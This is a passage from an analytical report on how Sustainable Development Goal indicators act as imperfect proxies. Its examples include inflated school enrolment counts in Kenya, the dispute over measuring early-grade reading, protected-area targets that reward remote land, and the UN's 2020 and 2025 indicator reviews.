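Enrolment's narrowness as a proxy for education cannot explain this pattern. The ministry and the surveyors were both trying to count the children in school, and neither was measuring how well they read. If enrolment's only fault were that it doesn't measure learning, the two counts would have agreed. They diverged when money came to depend on the ministry's count, and that was the inflated one. The people who reported it stood to gain from a higher number, while parents had no reason to tell an interviewer that a child was enrolled when she wasn't.

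The evidence is still circumstantial, because it consists of a gap and its timing. Honest record-keeping could explain some of the gap. Once schooling is free, a family loses nothing by registering a child who soon stops attending. The school may keep the child's name on the roll in good faith while the mother tells an interviewer that the child is not at school. Errors in population figures are a weaker explanation. An official enrolment rate divides the number of pupils by an estimate of the number of children. That estimate becomes less accurate as the last census ages, but the resulting error would grow gradually, not jump in a single year.

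Kimenyi and Mwabu (2011), in *Why Did Abolishing Fees Not Increase Public School Enrollment in Kenya?*, found that enrolment in Kenya's government schools stagnated after 2003 while private enrolment more than doubled. If the ministry undercounted private pupils, this shift would have lowered its figure relative to the surveys, so the shift can't explain the jump. The finding supports Sandefur's reading, but it isn't independent evidence, because Sandefur worked with both Kimenyi and Mwabu on Kenya's schools.

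The vaccination result built on a 2008 study of 193 countries. One objection to that study, published by the Center for Global Development, was that it compared almost 200 surveys that must have differed in many ways, yet tested only whether a country had an agreement with GAVI. GAVI also chose recipients by income, initially taking only countries below $1,000 per person, so recipients differed from other countries from the start. A difference-in-differences design accounts for differences that stay constant, but not for other changes that happened in poor countries at the same time.

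In both cases the pressure to improve the reported numbers came from payments. An international goal with no money attached might not have had the same effect on the records. The study is good evidence that self-reported counts become less reliable when income depends on them, but much weaker evidence that choosing a measure as an indicator is enough to make it unreliable.

GAVI ended the payments from 2013, thirteen years after they began and five years after the larger study. It then moved towards better checks on data, and *GAVI Moves on Better Data Verification* (Fan and McQueston, 2014) welcomed these as increasingly feasible. An earlier Center for Global Development commentary had warned against reading the 2008 study as an indictment of performance incentives in general. That seems right, because a funder can pay for results and have someone other than the recipient count them. But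 even an audited enrolment figure would not have shown whether Kenya's children could read.

### Learning becomes the indicator

SDG target 4.1 is that every girl and boy should complete primary and secondary school by 2030. The schooling has to be free, equitable and of good quality, and pupils have to learn something useful from it. Indicator 4.1.1 is the proportion who reach at least a minimum proficiency level in reading and in mathematics at three stages:

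- (a) in grade 2 or 3
- (b) at the end of primary school
- (c) at the end of lower secondary school

The UNESCO Institute for Statistics (UIS), the custodian agency, defines the minimum as a set of things a pupil can do, without reference to any particular test. Experts then work out which score on a given test matches that description, and a country's result is the share of pupils at or above that score. Countries can therefore use different tests, including PISA for 15-year-olds, PASEC in French-speaking Africa and LLECE in Latin America.

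For its first few years, target 4.1 had no indicator of whether children completed school, even though completion comes first in the target's wording. The 2020 comprehensive review added indicator 4.1.2, the share of young people who complete the last grade of each level within three to five years of the official graduation age. Both indicators are needed because 4.1.1 covers only pupils who are still in class. A country could raise its 4.1.1 score by losing its weakest pupils, but its completion rate would then fall.

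In 2019, 58% of pupils worldwide reached the minimum level in reading at the end of primary school, and as of April 2026 this was still the latest global estimate. The primary completion rate in 2019 was between 84.5% and 88%. Multiplying the two suggests that only about half of the world's children both finished primary school and could read at the minimum level. More recent results exist for richer countries. Average PISA scores in OECD countries fell by 15 points in mathematics and 10 in reading between 2018 and 2022.

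The completion rate can also rise without any improvement in learning. It has kept rising while the out-of-school rate has stalled, which the UN Statistics Division attributes to fewer pupils repeating grades. Across 118 countries, the share of primary pupils repeating a grade fell by about two-thirds on average between 2000 and 2024. The Division takes this to mean that school systems adjusted to the earlier surge in pupil numbers. But a ministry can also cut repetition by promoting every pupil automatically, whatever they have learned. The completion rate would improve in either case, and only testing pupils could show which had happened.

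### The dispute over the early grades

Early results are the most useful, because a child who can't read by grade 3 will struggle to learn much else and there is still time to help. They are also the scarcest. In 2023, comparable results for the end of primary and lower secondary school covered 60% of countries, with 46% of the population. For grades 2 and 3, they covered 20% of countries, with 16% of the population, and all of those results came from PASEC and LLECE (Montoya and Crouch, *On the way forward for SDG indicator 4.1.1a*, 2024). In October 2023, the UN's indicator committee moved part (a) from Tier I, its class for indicators with broad data coverage, to Tier II (IAEG-SDGs, *Tier Classification for Global SDG Indicators*, 2023).

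The Global Coalition for Foundational Learning's *Statement on the downgrade of SDG 4.1.1a to a Tier 2 indicator* warned that the committee planned to eliminate all Tier II indicators in 2025. Its signatories included senior officials at UNICEF, UNESCO, the World Bank and the Gates Foundation. The published rules were milder. They allowed a Tier II indicator to be deleted only if it had no data at all or had proved too hard for countries to produce, though they required data from at least 40% of countries for any newly proposed indicator.

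The argument was mostly about which tests should count. Many poor countries already had early-grade results from three sources that UIS did not accept. The Early Grade Reading Assessment (EGRA) is a short oral test that donors often use to evaluate their projects. UNICEF's household survey programme, MICS, includes a module on reading and arithmetic. The PAL Network is a group of citizen-led surveys in South Asia and East Africa, in which volunteers test children at home. These surveys began in the mid-2000s to make governments pay attention to how little pupils were learning, when the official indicators still measured enrolment.

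Montoya directs UIS and Crouch, who sits on its board, helped to create EGRA. They gave four reasons for leaving these tests out:

- Languages differ in how regularly their spelling follows their sounds, which affects how accurately a beginner reads. Nobody had documented an agreed way to adjust for this.
- The tests mostly cover skills that come before reading with understanding, such as recognising letters, and so fall below the agreed minimum.
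- An adult tests each child one to one, and few of the surveys check whether two adults would give the same child the same result.
- Many samples do not represent the whole country, and it is often unclear which children the surveyors left out.

Critics replied that the world accepts rough estimates of child mortality and could accept rough estimates of reading too. Montoya and Crouch answered that a death is a clear biological event, whereas learning is a long process that depends on culture. They were right that the analogy is loose, but the critics' practical point still holds. A government can decide whether it has a reading crisis without knowing precisely how its pupils compare with those in Peru.

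In June 2024 UIS offered to accept results from these tests if they met published criteria. The reading criteria require at least 20 score points, ten of them on comprehension, so a test designer may have to drop some simpler tasks to keep the test short enough for a seven-year-old. Edwards reports that some of the people who ran the citizen-led surveys responded bitterly. Baela Jamil, who leads the one in Pakistan, saw in the plan the "language of a new colonisation in assessments" and feared that poor countries would come to depend on foreign experts. Armando Ali, head of the PAL Network, pointed out that simple tools had first exposed the learning crisis. Crouch thought the criteria were "not that hard" and that organisations would manage.

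The committee recommended keeping every indicator with little data, and the current United Nations list still includes part (a) of indicator 4.1.1, which covers grades 2 and 3. Part (a) is probably still in Tier II, however. The UN Statistical Commission's *Joint report of the Inter-agency and Expert Group on Sustainable Development Goal* (2025) lists the indicators that the committee upgraded in November 2025, and 4.1.1 is not among them, nor was it among those upgraded a year earlier. The UN Statistics Division's 2026 list of tests used for reporting includes none of the three disputed sources, and early-grade coverage remains well below that of the later stages.

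### Accuracy against coverage

A school can count its pupils at almost no cost, but a reading test that is comparable across countries needs trained staff, a careful sample and years of technical work. The countries that can't afford one are often those that would learn the most from it, and rich countries are far more likely to take part regularly. The missing data is therefore a source of bias. If pupils in untested countries read less well than pupils in tested ones, an average of the available results will be too high.

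The UN faced the same problem with target 4.6, on youth and adult literacy and numeracy, and made the opposite choice. The original indicator was the proportion of people who reach a fixed level of proficiency in functional literacy and numeracy, and its data coverage was below 40%. Singapore proposed replacing it because of this low coverage, according to IAEG-SDGs' *List of 2025 Comprehensive Review proposals*. The 2025 review replaced it with the youth and adult literacy rate, which is close to the old MDG indicator and doesn't measure numeracy, although numeracy is part of the target.

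Montoya's *SDG 4.6.2* defines literacy as being able to read and write a short, simple sentence about everyday life with understanding. The data come from a test or from people's own reports. By this measure, 93% of the world's young people were literate in 2024. This figure is not comparable with the 58% for primary pupils, because both the ages and the standard differ, but a government could draw very different conclusions from one than from the other.

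The literacy rate does cover countries that lack test results. About 73% of countries in sub-Saharan Africa have a youth literacy figure from the decade to 2024. But worldwide, the number of countries with a figure fell from 133 in the previous decade to 119, even though the measure is cheap.

The UN Statistical Commission's *Report of the Inter-Agency and Expert Group on Sustainable Development Goal Indicators* (2024) favoured coverage, advising the designers of the next set of goals to consider indicators that miss some nuances of a target but keep to its spirit. The University of Oslo researchers had earlier recommended the reverse, that the choice of indicators should depend more on what the goals mean and less on which data are available.

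Sandefur and Glassman's method suggests a way to use both measures. They could estimate the error in official enrolment counts because household surveys had counted the same children. Similarly, a few countries with both a proper reading test and a self-declared literacy rate would show roughly how far self-declared rates can be trusted elsewhere. The expensive test doesn't have to cover half the world for that purpose. Dropping it from the official list because it covers too little of the world removes the means of checking the measure that replaced it.

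### What a test score leaves out

Even with full coverage, indicator 4.1.1 would measure only part of target 4.1. The target calls for free education, and the University of Oslo researchers point out that the indicators omit this. Reading and mathematics are also a small part of what people usually mean by a good education. A school could do well on both while its pupils learned no science and were afraid of their teachers.

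Counting only the pupils who reach minimum proficiency also hides a good deal of learning. If a school takes a class of children who can't recognise letters and brings all of them to just below the minimum, its score is still zero. A neighbouring school that coaches the five pupils closest to the minimum and neglects the rest will look better. Countries also choose which of the eligible tests to report from, as AI developers do with benchmarks, and a government with two sets of results has an incentive to report the higher one.

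For now there is fairly little incentive to inflate these scores, because the international tests sample a limited number of schools and a head teacher has little to gain from a good result. If a donor began to pay governments for each pupil who scored above the minimum, as GAVI once paid for each additional vaccinated infant, the results would need independent checking as well.

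## Protected areas: counting hectares instead of species saved

In the United Nations list, SDG target 14.5 is to "conserve at least 10 per cent of coastal and marine areas" by 2020. People protect parts of the sea to keep its species and habitats alive, so the area protected is a proxy for that goal. Negotiators wrote this proxy into the target itself, so even a perfect measurement of target 14.5 measures only the proxy. For water and schooling, the proxy came in later, when statisticians picked an indicator narrower than the target.

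The 10% came from the Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty with 196 parties. In 2010 they adopted Aichi Target 11, which was to conserve 17% of land and inland waters and 10% of the sea by 2020. In December 2022 they replaced it with Target 3 of the Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework, often called "30x30", which raised both figures to 30% by 2030. Both targets also call for the areas to represent the full range of ecosystems, connect with one another, and have effective and fair management. *Trade-offs between nature and people in Ethiopia's protected areas* (2026) notes that people assess and report on these qualities far less often than on area.

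Protected and conserved areas reached 10% of the sea in April 2026, six years after the target date, according to IUCN's *World reaches milestone for nature* (2026). IUCN, the International Union for Conservation of Nature, keeps the world database of protected areas jointly with the UN's environment programme. Protected and conserved areas now cover about 20% of land, O'Donnell and Pike report in *30×30 is within reach*. Conserved areas are places outside formal parks whose management benefits wildlife over the long term.

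### Rock and ice

Conservationists have long suspected that parks consist largely of "rock and ice". Joppa and Pfaff (2009), in *High and Far*, tested this in the 147 countries that had at least 100 km² of protected land. They divided each country into squares of one kilometre and modelled the chance that a square lay inside a protected area, given its slope, its height, its distance from roads and cities, its suitability for farming and the number of species in its ecological region. If a country had placed its parks representatively, none of these would predict anything. In most countries they did:

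| Protected land tends to be | Countries where this holds | Countries where the opposite holds |
|---|---|---|
| Steeper | 107 | 25 |
| Higher | 88 | 52 |
| Farther from roads | 108 | 26 |
| Farther from cities | 107 | 33 |
| Less suitable for farming | 76 | 56 |
| Richer in species | 50 | 80 |

The table leaves out countries without a statistically significant result. The split on farming could be due to chance, but the other splits are too lopsided for chance to explain.

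Joppa and Pfaff then used the model to give every square a predicted chance of protection. In the median country, the predicted chance was three times as high for squares inside protected areas as for squares outside. The parks with the strictest rules lay on even steeper and more remote land than the rest.

Cost is the likely reason. A government that protects a mountain ridge doesn't have to buy out farmers or turn away a mining company. The same applies at sea. *Prioritizing reducing impacts on species to minimize residual reserves* (Fleury, O'Hara and colleagues, 2026) describes governments meeting area targets with a few very large reserves in little-used waters, such as those around overseas territories. Conservation scientists call these "residual reserves" because they occupy the areas left over after other users have chosen theirs.

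### Two ways to add 1,000 square kilometres

*Making parks make a difference* (Pressey, Visconti and Ferraro, 2015) defines a protected area's impact as the difference between its outcome and what would have happened without it. Impact in this sense can differ greatly from the number of hectares protected.

Suppose a country is 1,000 km² short of its target for protected land. It can protect either a high plateau or a lowland forest beside expanding farms. Without a park, farmers would clear 2% of the plateau and 40% of the lowland forest over 20 years. A park would stop all clearing on the plateau, but guards couldn't patrol the whole lowland forest, and farmers would still clear 10% of it. Each place has ten threatened species that live nowhere else, and each species needs at least 700 km² of habitat to survive.

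| | Plateau | Lowland |
|---|---|---|
| Area added to the official total | 1,000 km² | 1,000 km² |
| Habitat left after 20 years without a park | 980 km² | 600 km² |
| Habitat left after 20 years with a park | 1,000 km² | 900 km² |
| Habitat saved by the park | 20 km² | 300 km² |
| Species saved by the park | 0 | 10 |

The lowland park saved fifteen times as much habitat as the plateau park, and it saved all ten of its species. The plateau's species would have survived without a park. The plateau park still looks better because it lost nothing, while the lowland park lost a tenth of its forest. Both parks count equally toward an area target, and the plateau park is cheaper.

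Fleury and colleagues did a similar exercise for the whole ocean, with 773 threatened species and four pressures on them: fishing, accidental catch, shipping and habitat damage. Their first plan covered 30% of every species' range at the lowest cost to commercial fishing, and it reduced the total impact of the four pressures by 17.3%. A second plan met the same 30% goal but also had to lower the pressure on each species. It shared about nine-tenths of its sites with the first plan, covered less than 1% more area and cost about 7% more, but it reduced the total impact by 21.0%.

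A third plan had no 30% goal and was designed only to reduce impact. It would cut impact by 19.6%, more than the first plan, while protecting about 12% of the ocean. Fleury and colleagues consider it politically unrealistic because it would close waters that industries depend on. The estimates for all three plans leave out boats that would move and fish elsewhere, so the true reductions would be smaller.

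### Whether expansion reached threatened species

Siting did not improve as the targets grew. *Bias in protected-area location and its effects on long-term aspirations* (Venter, Magrach and colleagues, 2018) compared land protected before 2004 with land protected between 2004 and 2014. In both periods, governments favoured places with little value for farming and did not favour places with many threatened vertebrates. The areas added in 2004–2014 brought 85 threatened vertebrate species under protection for the first time. Choosing sites for that purpose could have brought in 3,086 species with the same area, or 2,553 with the same money.

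Those larger numbers come from an ideal plan for the whole planet, which no government has ever been in a position to carry out. Still, it is hard to attribute a thirtyfold gap to coordination problems alone. An earlier paper, *Targeting Global Protected Area Expansion for Imperiled Biodiversity* (Venter, Fuller and colleagues, 2014), suggests that countries could afford to site protected areas much better. Protecting 17% of land in the way that cost farming least would adequately protect only 249 more threatened vertebrate species. Spending one and a half times as much could protect five times as many.

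*Global prioritization schemes vary in their impact* (Tjaden-McClement, Naidoo and colleagues, 2025) provides the best recent evidence on whether the pattern persists. Around 2000, conservation scientists published several maps of where protection should go. One, Biodiversity Hotspots, marked regions that had more than 1,500 plant species found nowhere else and had lost more than 70% of their habitat. Another, Last of the Wild, marked the largest areas with the least human activity. The researchers divided the world's land into 5 km squares and paired squares inside each map's priority areas with squares outside them in the same country and type of ecosystem. The paired squares also had similar elevation, farming potential, population, roads and general human footprint. The researchers compared how protection grew in the two groups before and after each map appeared.

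The hotspot map made no detectable difference to protection, which rose from 5.3% in 1980 to 12.1% in 2021 in the hotspot squares and from 4.4% to 11.3% in their partners. After Last of the Wild appeared, protection grew 0.14 percentage points a year faster in its areas than in their partners, or about 322,000 km² more over 19 years. Governments seem to have followed scientific advice when it was to protect land that few people wanted.

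The hotspot result is less secure than the other, because 86% of hotspot squares had no close enough match and dropped out of the comparison. The data also stop in October 2021, before governments agreed on the 30% target, so the study can't show whether the choice of sites has changed under it.

### Did the targets make siting worse?

Barnes, Glew and colleagues argue in *Prevent perverse outcomes from global protected area policy* (2018) that area targets have had perverse outcomes, or at least were bound to. They compare judging conservation by area to judging a health service by its number of hospital beds, without asking whether it has doctors or whether the patients live. They cite Goodhart's law and list ways that pursuing a percentage can go wrong. Governments protect places under no threat while places that urgently need protection wait. They create "paper parks", which exist in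 law but have few or no staff. A fixed budget has to cover more land, so existing parks get worse. Once a country passes the threshold, the pressure on it to do more disappears. That last risk already applies widely, since 51 countries and territories had passed 30% on land by 2024, according to the official progress report, Protected Planet (2024).

The placement studies don't show that the targets caused the bias, though these mechanisms are plausible. Joppa and Pfaff used a 2007 database, which predates the Aichi target, and most of the parks in it date from the twentieth century. Venter, Magrach and colleagues found the same preference for poor farmland before 2004 as after it. Their later period starts six years before the Aichi target and ends four years after it, so it can't isolate the target's effect. Governments already preferred cheap land, so most of this gap comes from a proxy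 that was too narrow from the start. The targets then gave them credit for protecting it, which may have made things worse.

False reporting explains little of the problem. When African governments reported more pupils or vaccinated infants than surveys found, the count was wrong, and an audit could correct it. But an auditor who visited the plateau in the example would find exactly the 1,000 km² of protected land that was reported, even though protecting it achieved almost nothing.

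Paper parks are closer to the border between the two. O'Donnell and Pike point out that bottom trawling and industrial fishing continue in many marine areas that count towards the 30%. These areas are legally designated, but a reader who sees "protected" will probably assume that trawling has stopped. *The Ocean Protection Gap Report 2026* (2026), by Together for the Ocean, a coalition that campaigns for 30x30, puts the effectively protected share of the ocean at 3.5%, about a third of the designated area.

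### Counting important sites and checking management

One way to improve the indicator is to count only the places that matter most for biodiversity. Key Biodiversity Areas are sites that meet numerical criteria in a global standard IUCN published in 2016. A site can qualify, for example, by holding at least 0.5% of the world population of an endangered species. *Extent, characteristics and policy applications of Key Biodiversity Areas* (Butchart, Crowe and colleagues, 2026) counts 16,596 of them.

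The SDG indicators now use these sites. Indicator 15.1.2 is the proportion of important land and freshwater sites that protected areas cover. The official wording of 14.5.1 still refers only to marine areas, but Butchart and colleagues describe calculating it from Key Biodiversity Areas as well. The marine indicator is therefore more demanding than its target.

The indicator averages the protected share of each site, so a small site counts as much as a large one. In a country with ten sites, fully protecting one unprotected marsh of 10 km² raises the indicator by ten points, while creating a desert park of 10,000 km² that contains none of the sites does not change it. Worldwide, the average has risen from 25% in 2000 to 44%, though the rise is slowing, and 32% of the sites are still entirely outside protected and conserved areas.

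A weakness of this indicator is that a country's score can fall when it learns more about its wildlife. *Changes in Key Biodiversity Area networks following national comprehensive assessments* (2025) documents this in 11 countries, whose average score fell from 56.2% to 45.5% between 2019 and 2024 because surveyors identified new sites that had no protection. Without the surveys, these countries would have kept their higher scores.

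The other repair is to assess how well each area is run. By 2024, 177 countries and territories had reported such an assessment for at least one protected area, but IUCN reports that the assessed areas cover less than 5% of the world's land and 1.3% of the sea. Protected and conserved areas covered 17.6% of land and 8.4% of the sea at the time, so the assessments covered under 30% of the protected land and about 15% of the protected sea. Some of the assessed areas presumably did badly. Assessments of whether areas are fairly governed cover only 0.22% of the protected area on land and 0.001% at sea.

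Neither fix measures impact. The plateau park would easily pass a management assessment, and if its ten species made it a Key Biodiversity Area, it would also raise the indicator for those areas. The SDG list includes an outcome measure, the Red List Index, which tracks the extinction risk of whole groups of species. It can show that species are declining, but not which parks are slowing the decline.

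### The case for counting area

Barnes and colleagues want governments to abandon area targets, but they concede that an area figure is simple, objective, comparable between countries and cheap to produce, and they call it a powerful motivator. Wildlife can take many years to respond to protection, so a minister waiting for species counts would learn the result long after leaving office. Governments protected about 5 million km² of ocean between 2024 and 2026, an area bigger than the European Union, although nobody knows how much they would have protected without a target.

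Protection also does some good even where siting is poor. *Forest Loss in Protected Areas and Intact Forest Landscapes* summarises a second study of 147 countries, in which Joppa and Pfaff compared protected land only with similar unprotected land. This shrank the apparent benefit in 80% of the countries, but protection still reduced the conversion of natural land to other uses in 75% of them. Remote land may also not stay remote. A road could reach the plateau in 40 years, and by then it might be impossible to create a park.

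That is a good argument for protecting some plateaus, but a weaker one for counting them the same as threatened forest. Joppa and Pfaff's matching method can distinguish the two, and Barnes and colleagues recommend applying it to all forest parks as a first step and reporting the deforestation avoided. The bias was described in print the year before governments adopted the Aichi target. The first official report to assess the 30% target in full, including its clauses on quality, appeared in 2024 and found too little data to judge whether the areas were effective. The next report is due in 2027.

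## How the SDG indicators were revised in 2020 and 2025

When an SDG indicator is found to be faulty, only the UN Statistical Commission can change the official list, on the advice of its indicator committee, the IAEG-SDGs. The Commission makes small refinements every year, and it reviewed the whole list in 2020 and 2025. There will be no third review, so the 2025 list will probably stand, apart from minor changes, until the goals expire in 2030.

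### Tiers of readiness

In 2016 the committee sorted the indicators into three tiers by how ready they were for use. A Tier I indicator has an internationally agreed method, and in every region where it applies, at least half the countries, with at least half the population, regularly produce data for it. Tier II indicators have a method but too little data, and Tier III indicators have no agreed method yet. Mixed indicators have components in different tiers.

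| | Tier I | Tier II | Tier III | Mixed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At adoption | 83 | 59 | 83 | 5 | 230 |
| December 2019 | 116 | 92 | 20 | 4 | 232 |
| November 2024 | 161 | 62 | 0 | 8 | 231 |
| November 2025 | 165 | 61 | 0 | 8 | 234 |

By March 2020, no indicators were left in Tier III. IAEG-SDGs credits custodian agencies, countries and expert groups with developing the missing methods fairly quickly.

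The tiers record whether countries can produce a number, not how well that number fits its target. In about 2018, Social Watch's *SDG indicators* counted 93 indicators in Tier I, the tier for those most ready to use, and found that 42 of them repeated or elaborated an MDG indicator. It also quoted a UN Women report that put only two of the gender goal's indicators in Tier I: the share of managers who are women and mobile phone ownership.

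### Yearly refinements

The yearly refinements are meant for small changes of wording. One of the eight that the committee proposed for 2025 corrected the title of indicator 17.4.1, which compares a country's debt payments with its export earnings. The title had mistakenly left out a type of income that the calculation had always included.

Two others went further. Target 17.9 is about support for developing countries and expressly includes cooperation between them. Its indicator used to cover all financial and technical assistance, but the new wording covers only official development assistance. Target 17.7 is about spreading clean technology to developing countries, but the new wording of its indicator also includes funding for developed ones. UNEP, the UN's environment programme, had asked for a worldwide figure, according to IAEG-SDGs' *List of 2025 Comprehensive Review proposals (68)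 received*. The new titles may describe the available data more accurately, but both are further from their targets than the old ones.

### Climate policy: counting plans, then emissions

Target 13.2 is to integrate climate change measures into national policies, strategies and planning. Indicator 13.2.1 counts the countries that have reported such plans to the UN's climate secretariat. This count closely matches the target, which covers only policies, but it is a much weaker measure of progress on Goal 13, which is to take urgent action against climate change. Nearly every country has submitted a plan under the Paris Agreement, so the count can hardly rise, whatever happens to emissions.

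The MDG list included carbon dioxide emissions in total, per person and per dollar of GDP. The SDG list kept only a version of the last, indicator 9.4.1, which measures carbon dioxide per unit of value added. Social Watch objected that this concealed the responsibility of rich countries, some of which emit little per dollar but a great deal per person. The ratio can also improve while emissions rise. If an economy doubles in size and its emissions per dollar fall by 30%, the country emits 40% more than before.

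The 2020 review added indicator 13.2.2, total greenhouse gas emissions per year. The SDG list had lacked an emissions total for about four years, although the MDG list had shown that one was feasible. Social Watch had complained about indicator 9.4.1 but not about the counting of plans, and it is unclear whether its complaint influenced the review.

This revision restored total emissions but not emissions per person, so half of Social Watch's objection still applies. A country can also lower its total by closing its steelworks and importing steel instead. Neither of the two indicators shows whether a country's plan affected its emissions.

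### Access to justice: crime, then disputes

Target 16.3 is to promote the rule of law and ensure "equal access to justice for all". It originally had two indicators. The first, 16.3.1, is the share of victims of violence who reported it to the authorities or another recognised body. The second, 16.3.2, is the share of prisoners still awaiting a sentence.

Before the 2020 review, researchers at the University of Oslo objected that these indicators reduced justice to criminal justice. A tenant facing an illegal eviction or a worker with unpaid wages would appear in neither figure. The researchers asked the UN to re-examine its most problematic indicators in 2020.

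The 2020 review added indicator 16.3.3, the share of survey respondents with a dispute in the past two years who turned to a formal or informal mechanism to resolve it. This covers the tenant and the worker, and because the survey is of the general public, it also includes people who never went to court. But the indicator doesn't measure whether the mechanism treated people fairly, so someone who spends three years in court and loses a good case counts as having had access to justice.

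In 2024 Forus, a network of civil society organisations, asked the committee to widen indicator 16.3.1 to cover violations against activists, religious minorities and trade unionists. The committee refused because it was unsure whether there was an agreed method or enough data.

Both changes kept the old indicators and added a new one. However, IAEG-SDGs lists Goals 13 and 16 among those furthest behind on data, with trend data (at least two data points since 2015) coverage below 30%.

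### The rules for 2025

Preparations for the second review began in November 2022, more than two years before the Commission took its decision in March 2025. The committee set three main conditions:

- The list should stay the same length.
- A proposed indicator must have an agreed method, which ruled out anything in Tier III.
- It must have data for at least 40% of countries and of the population in the regions where it applies.

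Even then, the committee would consider an addition only if the existing indicators missed a crucial part of a target or a new issue had emerged. It also discouraged proposals to add components to an existing indicator, since these add measures without changing the number of indicators.

Many indicators already on the list would have failed these tests. In late 2024, 32 of them had data for fewer than 30% of countries and another two had none, according to IAEG-SDGs' *2025 Comprehensive Review Process and result* (2025). The committee kept them all. The indicators' custodian agencies had already invested in them, and one of the review's principles was to respect existing investments. But the committee warned that if reporting had not improved by 2030, the indicators might be too complex or of too little interest to countries.

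### What happened to the 68 proposals

The committee accepted proposals from anyone during April 2024 and received 68. They comprised 42 revisions, 23 additions and three replacements. Nobody proposed a deletion. The committee published a reason for each proposal that it did not take further, and a count of those reasons gives this:

| Outcome | Proposals |
|---|---|
| Went to public consultation | 15 |
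| Refused over doubts about the method, documentation or data | 24 |
| Set aside as a mere clarification of wording | 23 |
| Refused for other reasons | 6 |

The total of 68 overstates the range of ideas. Singapore's foreign ministry made the same request about 15 aid indicators, and all of those fell into the wording group. Forus submitted 13 proposals, mostly about civil liberties and civil society, and all 13 failed for lack of an established method or data. The rule made this partly inevitable, because governments and international agencies pay for most official statistics, and a subject they have avoided measuring will rarely have data for 40% of countries.

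One of the six other refusals concerned indicator 8.10.1, which uses the number of bank branches and cash machines per 100,000 adults as a proxy for access to financial services. Belarus pointed out that as banking moves online, branches can close without anyone losing access. The committee replied that people in many developing countries still depend on branches and cash machines. Both were probably right, which suggests that the indicator now means different things in different countries.

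The 15 remaining proposals drew 741 responses during a month of public consultation. The number of comments had little effect on which proposals succeeded. An additional indicator on breastfeeding received 212 comments and failed, while Singapore's proposal to replace the literacy indicator received 29 and succeeded. The International Alliance for Responsible Drinking, an alcohol industry body, failed to get a measure of alcohol-related harm added alongside the one for consumption. Oxfam's proposal to add the Palma ratio, which compares the incomes of the richest 10% and the poorest 40%, also failed. Social Watch had complained about its absence about six years earlier.

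The Commission made 11 changes in the end:

| Subject and indicator | Change |
|---|---|
| Social spending (1.b.1) | Revised to the share that benefits the poorest 20% |
| Nutrition (2.2.4) | New: the share of young children and of women with a minimally varied diet |
| Livestock (2.5.2) | Revised to include breeds that live in several countries |
| Health services (3.8.1) | Revised measures for family planning, health workers and diabetes |
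| Health costs (3.8.2) | Revised to compare health spending with a household's discretionary budget |
| Medicines (3.b.3) | An index of access to health products replaces a measure of what clinics have available |
| Literacy (4.6.1) | The literacy rate replaces tested literacy and numeracy |
| Education for sustainability (4.7.1) | Revised to include climate education |
| Tourism (8.9.2) | New: the number of people who work in tourism |
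| Small industry (9.3.1) | Revised to accept national as well as international classifications |
| Urban infrastructure (11.c.1) | New: aid and other official funding for urban infrastructure |

Only eight of these came from the 68 proposals. The indicator changes on livestock, education for sustainability and urban infrastructure appear neither on the public list nor among the 15 proposals in the consultation.

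The new definition of the health-cost indicator is clearly more accurate. Suppose a family has $1,000 a year, needs $900 for food and other basics, and spends $50 on medicine. The medicine takes only 5% of the family's total budget, so a measure of large health spending would probably not count the family. But it takes half of what is left after the basics, and the new definition counts every household that spends more than 40% of that remainder on health.

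Other changes show how the data rule affects accuracy. Target 8.9 is about sustainable tourism. Spain proposed two indicators for it, one for jobs and one for the industry's greenhouse gas emissions. Only the jobs indicator had enough data, and the UN's tourism agency had proposed the same one, so the list now covers tourism employment but not tourism emissions. Target 11.c is to help the poorest countries construct sustainable and resilient buildings from local materials. Its original indicator measured financial support for such buildings, but the 2020 review deleted it without replacing it. The indicator added since then counts money for any urban infrastructure, including a motorway through a capital city.

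### A criticised indicator that stayed

Target 6.5 is to implement integrated water resources management, an approach that coordinates the competing uses of water across a river basin. Indicator 6.5.1 measures how far each country has done so, on a scale from 0 to 100. Countries score themselves roughly every three years.

The questionnaire has 33 questions in four sections, on laws and plans, institutions, management tools, and finance. Each question comes with descriptions to guide the score. For example, a country scores 0 for coordination between ministries if the ministries share no information and 100 if they share power over decisions. The indicator is the average of the four section averages. *Obscuring Complexity and Performing Progress* (Mdee, Ofori and colleagues, 2024) examined the 2020 answers from Colombia, Ethiopia, India, Malaysia and the UK. It reports that nobody independently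 assesses the answers and that governments apply the descriptions very differently. Colombia gave itself 80 for coordination while noting that its ministries only partly carried out what they had agreed. Ethiopia had much the same arrangements as the other countries and gave itself 50.

Anna Mdee later wrote, in the University of Leeds' *Fantasy indicators are masking the real problems in achieving the SDGs*, that the UK rates its water management as almost perfect, but the official results don't support that. UNEP's *Progress on implementation of Integrated Water Resources Management* (2024) lists the UK at 77 in 2017 and at 79 in both 2020 and 2023. France and Singapore reported a perfect 100 in every round.

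The UK's individual answers are easier to criticise. In 2020 it gave itself 100 for the participation of vulnerable groups because water companies aren't allowed to cut off households that can't pay. That protects poor customers, but it gives them no say in managing water. The UK also marked the gender question as not applicable, because its general laws supposedly ensure parity. Skipped questions are left out of the average. If the UK had scored zero on the gender question, its score for institutions would have fallen from 85 to 77, but its overall score only from 79 to 77. With 33 questions, a country can answer several generously without making its overall score look odd.

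Mdee and colleagues also interviewed water experts, who described unclear responsibilities and overlapping mandates in all five countries, regardless of their scores. This evidence is weaker than the survey answers because the interviews are mostly anonymous and some of the experts co-wrote the paper. Governments do not always rate themselves generously. Colombia's score fell from 57 to 41 between 2020 and 2023, and South Africa's fell from 71 to 60.

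UNEP, the custodian agency, rates the data quality as only "fair" but defends the exercise. It reports that 74% of countries held a strong consultation with interested groups in 2023, up from 45% in 2020, and that officials in Sri Lanka valued the process for the contacts it created. However, 21 countries reused their 2020 answers.

Academics had questioned indicator 6.5.1 in papers since at least 2016, but nobody sent the committee a replacement, and none of the 68 proposals in the 2025 review concerned it. A replacement would have had little chance, because 6.5.1 has data from 191 countries, some of the best coverage on the list. Coverage is that high because filling in a questionnaire takes a government so little effort. An independent assessment of water management would cost far more and might well produce data for fewer than 40% of countries.

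### Stability against accuracy

There are strong reasons to leave indicators unchanged. A country needs at least two measurements made in the same way to know whether things are improving, and a new definition can make the old figures unusable. An indicator added in 2025 has at most five years to show a trend before the goals expire. New indicators also cost money that statistical offices don't have. One estimate put the cost of monitoring just the Tier I and II indicators in 144 low- and middle-income countries at nearly $3 billion a year, and IAEG-SDGs reports that the extra funding many expected after 2015 largely did not arrive.

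Some revised indicators are easier to calculate for earlier years than others. An agency can do this for the new measure of health costs wherever old household surveys recorded what families spent, but it can't now survey people about disputes they had in 2016.

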